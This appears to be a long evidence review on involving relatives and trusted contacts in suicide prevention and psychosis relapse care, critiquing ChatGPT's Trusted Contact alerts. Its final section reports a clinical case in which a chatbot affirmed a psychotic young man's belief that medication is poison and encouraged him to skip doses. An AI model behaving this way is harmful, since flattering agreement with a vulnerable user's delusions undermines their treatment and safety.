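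Of the 26 young people who enrolled, 21 recruited a buddy. That is encouraging, but the study only accepted people who could name one, and some others declined to take part because they had nobody suitable. Depression scores fell over three months, while suicidal thoughts did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group and everyone was receiving other treatment, so depression scores might have fallen anyway. Participants also had trouble with notifications, which would be a serious problem for a service that relies on them in an emergency.

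In one US trial, clinicians met suicidal adolescents and their families once, in the emergency department, to teach them coping skills and plan for future crises. *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions*, a systematic review, reports that the trial had almost no effect on suicidal thoughts at the last follow-up (a standardised difference of −0.01) but moderately improved how the family functioned (0.53). So one meeting may change how relatives treat each other without changing how often the young person thinks of suicide. A text message from a company contains much less than that meeting and would probably not do more.

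An alert could still save someone in an emergency, because relatives can't respond to a danger they don't know about. Trials that average suicidal thoughts over months are poor at detecting that kind of benefit, so the null results don't show that an alert is useless then. They are a reason not to expect an alert to treat the underlying problem.

No trial appears to have compared supporters chosen by patients with supporters chosen by clinicians, trained supporters with untrained ones, or weekly calls with no calls. Nor does any trial appear to have tested notification against no notification among people who had all named a contact. The YST trials compared the whole package with none of it, so even if the fall in deaths is real, nobody knows which part caused it.

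A company with millions of users could separate some of these effects. It could randomly offer half of newly named contacts a short training session, and separately offer half of them a call from a counsellor after any notice. Every user would keep the existing protection. Deaths would be too rare to compare for years, but researchers could soon learn whether trained contacts respond faster, and whether users who agree to be asked feel safer or more exposed afterwards.

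### What it costs to be a supporter

The published outcomes of the YST trials cover the adolescents' thoughts, symptoms, treatment and deaths, but not how the 656 adults fared. Being the person a suicidal teenager relies on is a strain. A supporter may sleep with the phone beside the bed, hesitate to go on holiday, or take every unanswered message as bad news. If the teenager has asked them to keep the situation private, they may have nobody to discuss it with.

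Many people's first fear is of saying the wrong thing. Owens and colleagues (2011) interviewed relatives and friends of young adults in Britain who had died by suicide. The signs of danger had often been ambiguous, and even those who knew something was badly wrong saw a risk that acting would damage the relationship or make matters worse. An alert removes some of the ambiguity but not the fear, which it may increase by making the next conversation feel decisive.

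Supporters could raise these worries in YST's weekly calls, where staff answered questions and helped them feel more comfortable in the role. A supporter who had handled a conversation clumsily could ask about it before the next one. The programme also tells supporters that they are not responsible for the young person's choices, and OpenAI's notice to contacts includes a similar reassurance. That reassurance is true and worth including, but someone who has just read that their brother may be suicidal can easily forget a sentence in an alert.

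Guilt is likely to be worst after a missed notice. Suppose a woman silences her phone for a meeting and finds two hours later that ChatGPT has warned her about a friend. She may feel she failed him even if he is safe. If he has died, she will know from the notice exactly when she might have acted, and relatives bereaved by suicide often search for the moment they missed. Two people in the YST programme group died, one of them by suicide. Both died years after the support had ended, but the adults they had chosen may well have asked themselves what else they could have done.

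Having several supporters should ease this. A YST supporter could usually assume that two other adults were also paying attention. ChatGPT allows only one contact, who may reasonably conclude that everything depends on them. With two or three contacts, the responsibility would be shared and someone would be more likely to answer, although each might also wait for another to act. The service could reduce that risk by showing all of them when one has reached the user.

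Preparing supporters also matters to users, many of whom keep quiet because they do not want to be a burden. It is hard to persuade them otherwise if the system leaves a friend to deal with the problem alone. Programmes for families living with psychosis also treat relatives as people who need skills and support of their own. OpenAI could begin by offering a conversation with a trained counsellor to every contact who receives a notice, that night and again a week later.

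## Family intervention in psychosis and the effect of critical relatives

Family intervention is a structured programme that teaches patients and relatives about an illness and trains them in communication and problem-solving. Clinicians use it mainly for schizophrenia and related psychoses, and researchers have tested it in far more trials than the supporter programmes for suicidal teenagers. Those trials are the best evidence that relatives can help prevent a psychotic relapse. But the programmes grew out of the finding that patients whose relatives are very critical of them relapse more often.

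Hahlweg and Baucom (2022) recount in *Family therapy for persons with schizophrenia* that influential theories from the late 1940s onwards blamed schizophrenia on parents, mainly mothers. Research never supported these theories, but they led professionals to shun relatives or ignore their requests for information. Hospital stays then became much shorter in the 1960s, and many patients went home to unprepared families. The programmes that followed around 1980 treated relatives as people under strain who could help if shown how.

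### What happens in the sessions

A recent Norwegian trial in community mental health centres used a fairly typical programme, in which a full course ideally lasts four to nine months and involves one family at a time (Hansson, Romøren and colleagues, 2023, *The most important thing is that those closest to you, understand you*).

| Stage | Who attends | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance sessions | Patient and relatives separately | Tell the therapist what the illness has been like for them and what they need |
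| Planning | Patient and relatives together | List warning signs, write a crisis plan, draw a family tree and set goals |
| Education | Together | Learn about symptoms, treatment and the part stress plays in relapse |
| Communication practice | Together | Practise raising difficult subjects with less criticism |
| Problem-solving | Together | Choose one everyday problem, agree a plan and try it before the next session |

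One patient had problem-solving sessions every two weeks. She had expected them to be uncomfortably personal and was relieved that they focused on a specific problem instead of on her.

Other programmes vary in length and content. According to Hahlweg and Baucom, the effective early ones had about 20 sessions in the first year, and all the patients in them were on antipsychotic medication. NICE, England's guideline body, recommends that programmes last between three months and a year.

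Most programmes assume that some people have a lasting vulnerability to psychosis and that stress can trigger an episode. Medication controls the symptoms, while family sessions try to reduce stress at home. A father who learns that his son's silence and lack of drive are symptoms may stop calling him lazy. The sessions may also help patients keep taking medication and help relatives get them treated sooner when warning signs appear.

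The family sessions do not replace medication. In a Munich trial that Hahlweg and Baucom describe, every family received the programme, but some patients took a continuous low dose of medication while others gradually stopped and restarted only when early signs of relapse appeared. After 18 months, 4% of the patients on continuous medication had relapsed, compared with 35% of those who had gradually stopped.

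### How many relapses the programmes prevent

The most detailed synthesis is a Cochrane review by Pharoah, Mari and colleagues (2010), *Family intervention for schizophrenia*, which included 53 trials of programmes with more than five sessions. In the 32 trials that reported relapse at about a year, with 2,981 participants, the programmes cut the risk of relapse by 45% (risk ratio 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.62).

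In the family programmes, 290 of 1,488 people relapsed (19%), compared with 513 of 1,493 in standard care (34%). The programmes therefore prevented about one relapse for every seven families who took part. The review counted people who dropped out as having relapsed, so both percentages are probably too high, but the difference is large for a treatment that consists mostly of talking.

The programmes did not clearly reduce relapse at every follow-up. Three trials found no statistically significant effect at six months, and four found none at three years. The programmes also reduced hospital admissions at one year, but that result depended on three small trials.

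The evidence on suicide is limited. Seven trials with 377 participants recorded 17 suicides, with no clear difference between the groups (risk ratio 0.79, interval 0.35 to 1.78). This interval is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm, so a company can't cite these trials as evidence that involving relatives prevents suicide.

The trials were also poorly reported. Only eight of the 53 described how they randomised people, and only one explained how it hid the next assignment from staff and participants. Some small trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Twenty-eight of the trials came from China, where other research had found that many trials described as randomised were not. Removing the Chinese trials weakened the effect on relapse only a little. Pharoah and colleagues still warn that their results may overestimate the benefit, which seems right.

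*Family interventions for relapse prevention in schizophrenia* (Rodolico, Bighelli and colleagues, 2022), a larger and more recent analysis, compared 11 kinds of programme across 90 trials with 10,340 participants. It was a network meta-analysis, which can rank treatments that no trial has compared directly by using trials that compared each of them with other treatments. Nine of the 11 programmes reduced relapse at 12 months, with odds ratios from 0.18 to 0.63 against usual treatment. If 34% of people relapsed under usual treatment, as in the Cochrane review, between about 9% and 25% would relapse with these programmes.

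The two exceptions were crisis-oriented programmes and family education lasting two sessions or fewer, neither of which significantly reduced relapse. They may still have a small benefit, since a non-significant result does not rule one out. These programmes are the most relevant to alerts because they are the closest to what a trusted contact gets, but even they had relatives meet a professional in person.

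Longer education about the illness, without skills training, did better than the more elaborate programmes. Confidence in these comparisons ranged from moderate to very low, so the exact ranking may change. Still, the result suggests that relatives need time with someone who can explain the illness more than they need an elaborate method.

The benefits may fade in people who have recently become ill. *Do Family Interventions Improve Outcomes in Early Psychosis?* (Claxton, Onwumere and Fornells-Ambrojo, 2017) reviews 14 studies of these programmes in the first years of illness. Most programmes had a fixed number of sessions, ranging from 5 to 18 apart from a single three-hour workshop. By the end of treatment, the risk of relapse was 42% lower than in the comparison groups (risk ratio 0.58, 0.34 to 1.00). At follow-up the difference had disappeared (0.98, 0.32 to 2.99).

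That follow-up result comes from only three studies. In one of them, the comparison group was people who had no family to take part or had refused the programme, so they may have differed in many ways from those who took part. The fading is still plausible, because a family that copes well in the month after a course may need help again two years later. Claxton and colleagues suggest top-up sessions.

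*Next of kin involvement in mental health care services* (Prien, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) is the newest synthesis and covers 50 reviews across many mental disorders. The reviews generally reported benefits for patients and relatives, but most were of poor quality, and only eight met all the quality criteria that applied to them. Another decade of reviews has therefore not removed the doubts about the original trials. Family programmes very probably reduce relapse for about a year, but the size of the reduction is hard to estimate.

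### How researchers measure criticism

Expressed emotion measures criticism, hostility and over-involvement in how a relative speaks about a patient. The name is misleading, because a quiet, resentful family can score higher than a warm, talkative one.

The standard measure of expressed emotion is the Camberwell Family Interview, in which a trained interviewer talks to a relative about the patient and raters score the answers. According to Hahlweg and Baucom, a relative counts as high in expressed emotion after making more than six critical comments or scoring three or more on a scale of emotional over-involvement. "He's too lazy to get up, and I'm sick of it" is a criticism, while "he sleeps until noon" may be only a description. Over-involvement covers extreme self-sacrifice or protectiveness, such as a mother giving up her job and friends to watch over an adult son who could manage some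 things alone.

In 1976, Christine Vaughn and Julian Leff combined data on their own patients with data from an earlier London study and looked at who relapsed in the nine months after leaving hospital. Patients who went home to relatives high in expressed emotion relapsed much more often than the others, a finding that made the measure famous. Among patients with such relatives, relapse was more common in those who spent more than 35 hours a week face to face with the relative, and most common in those who also took no medication.

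Most later studies replicated the result, but some notable ones did not. *Recent Developments in Expressed Emotion and Schizophrenia* (Kavanagh, 1992) reviewed the research up to the early 1990s and found a median relapse rate of 48% in homes high in expressed emotion and 21% in the others. *Expressed Emotion and Psychiatric Relapse* (Butzlaff and Hooley, 1998), a meta-analysis prompted partly by the failed replications, found an average correlation of about 0.3 between expressed emotion and relapse across 27 studies of schizophrenia. If half of all patients relapsed and half lived with highly critical or over-involved relatives, that correlation would correspond to relapse rates of roughly 65% for patients living with such relatives and 35% for the rest.

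They also found a stronger link in mood disorders than in schizophrenia. This matters for ChatGPT's Trusted Contact because many users who discuss suicide will be depressed rather than psychotic.

### Does criticism cause relapse?

Living with a critical relative may be stressful enough to bring on an episode. Alternatively, relatives may criticise patients more because their worsening illness makes them harder to live with, and the criticism may play no part in the later relapse. Both could be true, in which case families could get stuck in a cycle where symptoms provoke criticism, which makes the symptoms worse.

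Some evidence suggests that criticism is not only a reaction to severe illness. Researchers usually interview relatives before the relapse they are trying to predict. Hahlweg and Baucom also report that expressed emotion is not correlated with how many symptoms patients had on admission, with aggressive behaviour, or with unemployment in the months before. Kavanagh thought that confounding (a third factor that affects both criticism and relapse) did not seem to explain the link. However, Kuipers and Bebbington's early review, *Expressed emotion research in schizophrenia*, notes that one research team attributed its own positive result to confounding.

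These checks are useful but incomplete. A count of symptoms on one day may miss a slow decline that a mother has watched for months. The finding about hours of contact is also ambiguous. It suggests that more exposure does more harm, but patients who are too unwell to work or see friends also spend more time at home.

Randomised trials provide better evidence because chance decides which families get help. Relapse falls when clinicians work with families, so if the trials are sound, something in the programmes must protect patients. The programmes may also reduce expressed emotion, as intended. In three of the Cochrane trials, with 164 families, fewer families were high in expressed emotion after the programme than after standard care (risk ratio 0.68), though results varied considerably between trials.

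But the programmes change several things at once. In ten trials in the Cochrane review, patients in the programmes were 40% less likely to take their medication poorly. Pharoah and colleagues speculate that better use of medication may be the main way the programmes work, although in one of the trials it did not seem to fully explain the results. Earlier action on warning signs could also account for part of the benefit.

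In studies of early psychosis, Claxton and colleagues found that relatives' criticism fell by the end of treatment, but over-involvement did not. The fall in criticism disappeared when they excluded one study of a self-help course for carers. Treatments can also help prevent relapse without involving relatives. *Psychosocial and psychological interventions for relapse prevention in schizophrenia*, a summary by the British health service body SPS, reports that cognitive behavioural therapy and teaching patients about their illness also reduced relapse at one year, again with limited confidence in the estimates.

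Criticism probably contributes to relapse in some patients, and their illness probably provokes some of the criticism. A firmer answer would need trials that measure criticism repeatedly, to see whether it falls before the risk of relapse does and whether patients benefit most when their families' criticism falls most. A company planning to alert relatives doesn't need to settle the question, because even if criticism is only a sign of a household under strain, a frightening message would reach that household at a bad time.

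The measure seems to work reasonably well across cultures. In *Caregiving processes and expressed emotion in psychosis, a cross-cultural, meta-analytic review*, O'Driscoll, Sener and colleagues (2019) found 96 studies that used the Camberwell interview. In the 34 they pooled, patients exposed to high expressed emotion were 95% more likely to relapse. Relatives' scores did not differ significantly by region.

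The same behaviour may still mean different things in different places. A mother who cooks, cleans and makes appointments for her 30-year-old son might seem over-involved in Oslo but ordinary in a place where most adults live with their parents. Claxton and colleagues note that researchers have trouble separating over-involvement from care even within one country. The treatment evidence also has gaps, because all 53 trials in the Cochrane review came from Australia, Canada, China, Europe and the United States. The review therefore does not show how well the programmes work in Africa, South America or India.

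### What patients valued, and why the therapist mattered

Trials can show that relapse fell, but not how patients experienced the sessions. Hansson and colleagues interviewed 13 Norwegian patients with psychotic disorders. Nine had taken part in the full programme's alliance and joint sessions, and the other four had a shorter form of family involvement with separate and joint conversations.

Most of all, they valued being understood. John (the names are pseudonyms) said his father had finally grasped that something was wrong, and now pushed him less and listened better. Emily's aunt, who had once told her to stop taking her medication or stop gaining weight, had become more patient. Axel, in turn, realised that he had been too absorbed in his own problems to see how hard life had been for his family.

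The therapist made many of these conversations possible. Caroline found it hard to tell her parents how she felt, and was glad that the therapist could explain it to them calmly and answer their questions. She particularly liked choosing what the therapist would tell them. Rita's husband and mother had the therapist's mobile number. When they worried about how little she was eating, she preferred them to ring the therapist rather than take out their frustration on her.

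Even with this help, some patients dreaded involving their families. Martin feared being a burden, a fear that also keeps many suicidal people from telling anyone. Caroline lived with her parents, who were already seeing the therapist without her, and she spent weeks worrying about the first joint meeting. Her fears proved unfounded, but she had a professional to reassure her beforehand.

Several patients wished that someone had involved their families sooner. The unit told Susannah's husband nothing until six months after she first went into hospital, although he had needed the information most at the start. Her account is a fair argument for telling relatives early, and the research on criticism does not justify withholding information from them.

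*Clinicians' perceptions of family involvement* (Hestmark, Romøren and colleagues, 2023) reports on 13 focus groups with staff from the same trial. Staff said relatives needed to express anger, guilt and fear without the patient in the room and without anyone judging them. This seemed to lower tension at home and made relatives easier to work with. One clinician called these separate sessions "gold", because hearing a family's pain made it easier to think well of people who had arrived shouting.

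Some described themselves as diplomats who, at a patient's request, put into words what the patient was experiencing. They also gave relatives a direct line for questions, ideally set up during a calm period.

Hestmark and colleagues report that some relatives remained critical, over-involved or neglectful despite the programme, or opposed the treatment. Staff still thought it was worth meeting them, partly to learn how the family worked and, as a last resort, to help the patient keep some distance. An automated alert cannot assess whether a patient needs that distance, and alerting a hostile or controlling relative carries risks well beyond relapse.

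Both studies probably make the programme look better than it is. The researchers had helped to introduce it, and clinicians chose which patients to invite for interview. All 13 patients had agreed to involve their families. People who had refused might have explained why a relative should not be contacted, and their views would be especially useful to a company designing alerts.

### What happens when an untrained relative gets an alert

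Trusted Contact does not currently list psychosis as a trigger, but people with psychosis have a high risk of suicide, so some of its users will have both. A man with schizophrenia might name his father, whom he lives with, as his contact. On reading that his son may be suicidal, the father might go straight to his son's room, demand to know what is wrong, ask whether he has stopped his tablets and tell him that he is frightening his mother. The father would be acting out of love, but a family programme would spend months helping him change much of this behaviour.

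The alert also lacks most of what the Norwegian patients found helpful. Nobody has talked to the father alone about his fears, explained his son's symptoms to him or agreed with the son on what to tell his father. The father may not read OpenAI's advice to contacts before he reaches the bedroom.

A company can't use the results of family intervention trials as evidence for its alerts. The trials tested repeated meetings with a trained professional, usually alongside medication, and the shortest courses did not clearly prevent relapse. An alert prompts the kind of anxious, unplanned contact that the meetings were designed to change. If it also leads a worried parent to spend every evening watching an adult child, it could increase the hours of contact that Vaughn and Leff found risky.

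None of this evidence shows that alerts make people with psychosis worse. Researchers measured expressed emotion in relatives who were closely involved with the patient, often for many hours a week, and one difficult conversation is a much smaller exposure. When someone may die that night, a clumsy intervention is usually better than none. Many relatives are calm and kind without any training. Even in the more critical homes, about half of the patients in the studies Kavanagh reviewed did not relapse.

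Adults can also reduce the risk by choosing their contact carefully. The best choice may be a steady friend or a sister who lives elsewhere, rather than the person who worries most. OpenAI could help by asking users, when they sign up, how their intended contact usually reacts to bad news.

A crisis might still be a good time to offer a family programme, and an alert could be a way to introduce it, provided that a local service has places and the user agrees. *A systematic review of the international published literature*, on care for people with long-term mental health problems, cites the view that families are easiest to engage when the illness is acute. It also reports that programmes work better when they include the patient as well as the relatives.

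If OpenAI extends its alerts to psychosis, it should test them first with families who have completed a family intervention programme, then with families who have not. The researchers should count relapses and also ask users about criticism and monitoring at home. For example, a father might stop one emergency and then check his son's phone every night for a year, and the researchers would need to ask the son what that was like.

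## Relapse signatures and relatives who watch for them

Many family programmes have patients and relatives list warning signs together. A relapse signature is a more exact version of that list, recording which early changes precede one person's relapse and in what order. If a company wants to alert contacts to signs of psychosis or mania, and not only to talk of suicide, it could use a relapse signature that the user helps to write as the trigger.

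The psychologist Max Birchwood did much to develop the idea in Birmingham, England. *Predicting relapse in schizophrenia* (Birchwood, Smith and colleagues, 1989) described a monitoring system in which patients and their families did the observing. His group later turned it into a method that a clinician can work through with an individual patient.

### How to build a signature

The clinician first asks what the patient believes about relapse, because someone who feels helpless may panic or do nothing when the first signs appear. They then trace the most recent episode backwards along a timeline from the day the patient was referred for treatment. A birthday, a heatwave or a news story can help the patient remember how they were sleeping and what they were thinking at the time.

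Next, the patient sorts through 55 cards, each naming a possible early sign, from trouble sleeping to receiving personal messages from the television. They pick out the signs they recognise and put them in the order they appeared. They can reword the cards and add missing signs.

The patient and clinician then divide the signature into three stages and agree on an action for each. The earliest signs are vague, so the first actions are low-risk, such as rest or a phone call. A higher dose of medication is usually reserved for when the pattern has clearly progressed. The patient and any relatives involved keep copies of the plan and rehearse it, including what to do if the patient denies that anything is wrong.

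One of the group's patients was a 45-year-old mother of three who had had delusions of guilt and persecution. This is a shortened version of her plan.

| Stage | Her signs | Her actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feeling inadequate, checking herself for faults, restlessness | Meditation, time to herself, support from her partner and mother, a call to her mental health worker |
| 2 | Racing thoughts, elation, a night without sleep, suspicion of people close to her | Distraction, an agreed dose from an emergency supply, daily contact with services if needed |
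| 3 | Severe paranoia, belief that God is punishing her or that the devil possesses her | Hospital or respite care |

This was the second version of her plan. Under the first, she went two nights without sleep and took no medication, and her partner called for help. Some months after they revised the plan, she rang for an urgent visit herself, when she only half believed that she might be the devil. Her symptoms soon settled.

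A signature for mania might look different. In an invented example, a teacher's first sign is waking at five full of energy, so she cancels her evening plans and keeps to a fixed bedtime. In the second stage, she messages dozens of old friends at night and starts spending heavily, so she calls her nurse and her husband looks after her bank card, as they agreed. In the third, she hardly sleeps and believes she has been chosen to reform the country's schools, and her husband asks for an assessment that day. The first stage may feel to her like a good week, which is one reason to have a second observer.

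Morriss, in *Early warning symptom intervention for patients with bipolar affective disorder*, compares this training to teaching heart patients to recognise symptoms and get treatment early. The comparison is fair up to a point, but mania can convince patients that they are healthier than ever.

Patients can help identify their relapse signatures without accepting a diagnosis. One 24-year-old man still believed that a famous rock band had stolen his music, but he could identify the low mood and self-neglect that had come before that belief. In 1985, Heinrichs and colleagues found that 63% of patients still recognised that they were getting worse until the day they relapsed. The first alert should therefore go to the patient in many cases, but the remaining patients need someone else to notice that they are getting worse.

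A signature also becomes clearer with each relapse, so it is least reliable for someone who has been ill only once.

### How well early signs predict a relapse

Birchwood and Smith's team followed 19 patients, eight of whom relapsed. A score of 30 or more on their questionnaire picked out five of the eight and wrongly flagged two of the 11 who stayed well. The result is respectable, but the sample was tiny and the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the data.

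Two systematic reviews have since covered the larger studies. *Assessing early signs of relapse in psychosis* (Eisner, Drake and Barrowclough, 2013) included 11 studies that tracked signs as they happened. *Systematic review of early warning signs of relapse and behavioural antecedents* (Gleeson, McGuckian and colleagues, 2023) included 72 studies of relapse and of smaller changes in symptoms, but only seven results on accuracy could be pooled.

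| Review | Sensitivity (relapses caught) | Specificity (non-relapses correctly cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| Eisner and colleagues | Median 61%, range 10 to 80% | Median 81%, range 38 to 100% |
| Gleeson and colleagues | Pooled 71%, range 10 to 95% | Pooled 64%, range 38 to 93% |

On these figures, early signs miss roughly three or four relapses in ten and raise a false alarm for between a fifth and just over a third of people who stay well.

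The ranges are wide partly because researchers measured different things. The papers that Eisner and colleagues discuss use at least 15 definitions of relapse. Signs tend to appear two to three weeks before a relapse, but some studies checked for them only once a month, which would catch between a quarter and a half of them too late. In other studies, patients got extra medication when signs appeared. If the medication prevented a relapse, a correct warning would have counted as a false alarm.

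The choice of signs matters at least as much. Gleeson and colleagues describe a study by Gaebel and Riesbeck of 135 people who had had a first episode of psychosis. A score based on general signs detected 95% of relapses but correctly ruled out relapse in only 40% of the cases without one. A score based on more specific signs detected only 49% of relapses but correctly ruled out relapse in 80% of the cases without one.

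Poor sleep is one general sign of relapse. In several studies that questioned patients every day, it came before worse paranoia or hallucinations, so it is worth noticing. But people with schizophrenia, like anyone else, also sleep badly because of a new baby, an exam or hot weather. Suspicion of a close friend is rarer and therefore more informative, but by the time it appears the person may no longer trust whoever asks about it.

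Comparing people with their own past probably helps detect relapse. In a 1988 study by Subotnik and Nuechterlein, symptom scores detected 59% of relapses when the researchers compared patients with other patients, and 71% when they compared each patient with their own scores from a stable period. Specificity was 88% for both comparisons, though they used slightly different symptoms.

The value of an alarm also depends on who is being monitored. *The ILIA study*, the protocol for a trial of smartphone monitoring, reports that almost 40% of people with schizophrenia return to hospital within a year of discharge. At the pooled accuracy above, a little over half of all alarms would be right in a group with that relapse rate. At the same accuracy, only about one alarm in 700 would be right among ChatGPT users in general, about 0.07% of whom show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given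 week. A service could therefore reasonably watch for lost sleep in users who have asked it to, but not in everyone.

### Does acting on the signs prevent relapse?

The evidence is better for bipolar disorder than for schizophrenia. Perry and colleagues (1999) randomly assigned some patients with bipolar disorder to learn to recognise their own early signs of relapse and seek treatment quickly. These patients went longer before their next manic episode than the comparison group, and did better socially and at work.

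Lobban and colleagues (2010) tested whether ordinary community staff, mostly psychiatric nurses, could teach the same skills. They randomly assigned 23 teams in north-west England either to receive training or to carry on as usual, and 96 patients took part. Patients of the trained staff had better social functioning. The researchers designed the trial mainly to see whether the approach was practical.

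Cochrane's *Interventions for helping people recognise early signs of recurrence in bipolar disorder* (2007) found 11 randomised trials. Patients who learned to recognise their early signs had a first recurrence at 57% of the rate of those in usual care (hazard ratio 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.82), and fewer were hospitalised. However, only six of the trials supplied data on recurrence, and if the other five found less benefit, the true benefit is smaller.

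Cochrane's *Training to recognise the early signs of recurrence in schizophrenia* reports that 23% of people relapsed with such training, compared with 43% with usual care, across 15 trials with 1,502 participants. The reviewers rated this evidence as very low quality. Only one of the 34 trials in the review tested training in early signs without another psychological treatment, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from watching for signs. Successful training seemed to take about 12 sessions with a highly skilled therapist.

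A newer review may separate the effect of training people with bipolar disorder to recognise early signs from the effect of other psychological treatment. In *Interventions for helping people recognise early signs of recurrence*, Gupta, Astill Wright and colleagues (2025) plan to compare this training with usual care and, separately, with psychological treatment that doesn't cover early signs.

### ITAREPS and the psychiatrists who did not act

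Two research programmes have moved this kind of monitoring onto phones. The older one, ITAREPS (the Information Technology Aided Relapse Prevention Programme in Schizophrenia), began in Prague and needed only text messages. GAMIAN-Europe (2015), a patients' organisation, explains that the patient and a relative each get a text every Thursday and answer ten questions about early signs by texting back ten numbers. This takes two to five minutes.

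Software compares the answers with the previous week's. If the score passes a threshold, the psychiatrist gets an email requesting immediate treatment, according to a copy of the first randomised trial's registration on MedPath. In a second trial, registered for 150 patients over 18 months, the email prompted the psychiatrist to raise the antipsychotic dose by 20% (registration copied on trials.co).

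In ITAREPS, relatives supply the information and a professional receives the alert, whereas ChatGPT's Trusted Contact sends the alert to the relative. ITAREPS makes better use of what each side knows, because a mother can see that her son has stopped eating with the family and a psychiatrist can change his prescription.

An early study, *The Information Technology Aided Relapse Prevention Programme in Schizophrenia* (Španiel, Vohlídka and colleagues, 2008), followed 73 patients and 56 relatives and reported a 77% fall in hospitalisations. But it compared patients with their own past rather than with a separate group. People often join such programmes after a bad year, so the next year would probably have been better anyway. At least one of the researchers worked for Eli Lilly, which makes antipsychotics.

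The first randomised trial was less encouraging. When the researchers compared all patients as originally assigned, the programme did not clearly keep more of them out of hospital. They attributed much of this to the psychiatrists. *Early Signs Monitoring to Prevent Relapse in Psychosis and Promote Well-Being*, the protocol for a later trial, reports that ITAREPS psychiatrists followed the instructions only 39% of the time.

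Patients whose psychiatrists raised the dose after an alert spent fewer days in hospital and cost less to treat. This suggests that acting on alerts helps, but those patients may have been easier to reach or more willing to take a higher dose, which could explain the difference instead. Some of the psychiatrists who did nothing may also have been right. Early signs are often not followed by a relapse, so raising the dose after every alert would give many people extra side effects for no benefit.

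The 39% figure is discouraging for a company that alerts friends and relatives, because the recipients were doctors who had joined a trial, knew their patients and had instructions in writing. Untrained contacts might respond more often, out of love or alarm, but there is little reason to expect them to respond better.

Texting relatives can work when they have a clear, regular task. In a Chinese community with few health services, researchers texted patients and the family members who supervised their medication. Of the 120 patients in this group, 26 (22%) relapsed, compared with 40 of the 117 (34%) who received only free medicine. The texted group also took their medication more reliably, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone predicting a relapse.

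### EMPOWER and daily self-monitoring

EMPOWER, a later programme in Glasgow and Melbourne, gave patients more control. Under its protocol, the researchers planned to recruit up to 120 people from eight community mental health services and follow them for a year. They randomised whole services, not individuals, to the programme or usual care.

Participants answered daily questions in an app about mood, anxiety, hearing voices, suspicious thoughts and other signs, and could add signs of their own. After each set of answers, the app sent a message with advice or an encouraging quotation. The first 28 days established each person's baseline, according to *Developing a Hypothetical Implementation Framework of Expectations for Monitoring Early Signs*. A clinician then assessed any significant change from it.

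*Using EMPOWER in daily life* adds that three peer support workers helped participants set up the app and phoned them every two weeks. Anyone without a smartphone received one. According to *Understanding Implementation of a Digital Self-Monitoring Intervention for Relapse Prevention in Psychosis*, the response to a change could begin with self-help, then involve a professional and the person's carer, if they had one, and finally the whole clinical team. These steps are close to the staged plan in a relapse signature.

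EMPOWER was a feasibility trial that tested whether people would use the system and whether a full trial was practical. It was too small to determine whether the app prevents relapses. Its design is still a better model for a chatbot than that of ITAREPS, because the patient sees the data first and need not share an ordinary bad night with anyone else. However, the app bases each person's baseline on the first 28 days, so if someone is already becoming ill during that period, it will treat the illness as normal.

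Researchers are still working out how to get clinics to use such systems. *Implementation strategies for digital relapse prevention in schizophrenia* (Hiller, Prietzel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem from within a randomised trial. The problem deserves as much attention as the software, given the experience of ITAREPS.

### Why patients and relatives hold back

Families often don't take part even when a trial invites them. Peters, Pontin and colleagues (2011) report in *Involving relatives in relapse prevention for bipolar disorder* that the trial by Lobban and colleagues had 56 patients in the group whose staff received the training. Of these, 38 had a relative who saw them often enough to be eligible, and only ten relatives attended all six sessions.

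To find out why, the researchers interviewed 21 patients, 21 staff and ten relatives. Most saw why involving families could help. Staff liked having "another pair of eyes", and relatives felt less helpless once they knew what to look for and whom to call. But daytime appointments clashed with work, and some patients didn't want to worry their families or felt they needed to protect themselves from them.

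Confidentiality was a problem even when patients and relatives got on. One woman's mother did not know about her drug use. Her care coordinator offered to leave that subject out, but she still refused to involve her mother. Another patient had something to discuss but stayed silent while her husband was in the room, and told the coordinator only on the way out. Relatives can give clinicians information, but involving them can also lead patients to withhold some.

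Strained relationships made it harder to involve relatives. One patient said they would never let their parents take part in decisions about their care, and always named the duty social worker instead. Another patient's mother sometimes joked about ringing the care coordinator. The patient knew what that meant and went quiet. A relative who has a list of warning signs can use it to threaten the patient, or make the patient feel threatened without meaning to.

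Staff had their own reasons to hesitate to involve families. Family sessions took longer, couples argued, and tearful relatives needed support afterwards. One coordinator admitted that when a patient said no to involving the family, it was tempting to agree quickly and move on.

Before the EMPOWER trial, Allan, Bradstreet and colleagues held 25 focus groups in Glasgow and Melbourne with 88 staff, 40 carers and 21 patients (*Perspectives of patients, carers and mental health staff on early warning signs*, 2019). Everyone agreed that early signs were worth noticing, but they disagreed about what to do next, mostly because they feared different things.

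Patients feared how people would react if they mentioned early signs of relapse. One was scared that people might end up "watching your every move", and others expected to go back to hospital. Some had reported signs promptly and got no useful help, which made them less inclined to try again. An alert that nobody acts on may discourage users in the same way.

Carers often spotted changes that staff did not want to hear about. One said she rang to say she was really concerned and was told that her son was doing really well. Carers also worried that if they persuaded services to step in, the person they cared for would feel betrayed.

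When patients showed signs of relapse but did not report them, staff tended to conclude that they lacked insight. Some patients said they knew what was happening but were afraid of what staff would do. A company reviewing chats could easily make the same mistake and assume that a user who plays down his symptoms is unaware of them.

People also disagree about what counts as a sign. A care coordinator in Peters and colleagues' study described a woman whose family watched her sleep closely and magnified a single bad night, while she tried to minimise it. Either she or her family could be right about a particular night. Agreeing beforehand that one bad night means an early bedtime and two mean a call to the nurse would at least reduce the arguments.

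Both studies relied on people willing to talk to researchers, and patients made up only a seventh of the focus-group participants. People who most dislike being monitored were probably the least likely to take part.

### What a chatbot could see, and what it would miss

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. After six weeks on medication, he had improved little. His parents noticed that he was becoming secretive and avoiding people. He used to spend a few hours gaming or on social media, but now spent most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah.

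The parents could see that something had changed but not what their son was typing. A peer support worker who had won his trust learned that the chatbot, Noah, had agreed with the patient that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The team switched him to a long-acting injection, with his and his parents' agreement. They also helped him delete the chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and limit his use to short supervised tasks. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he grew disappointed with Noah for misleading him.

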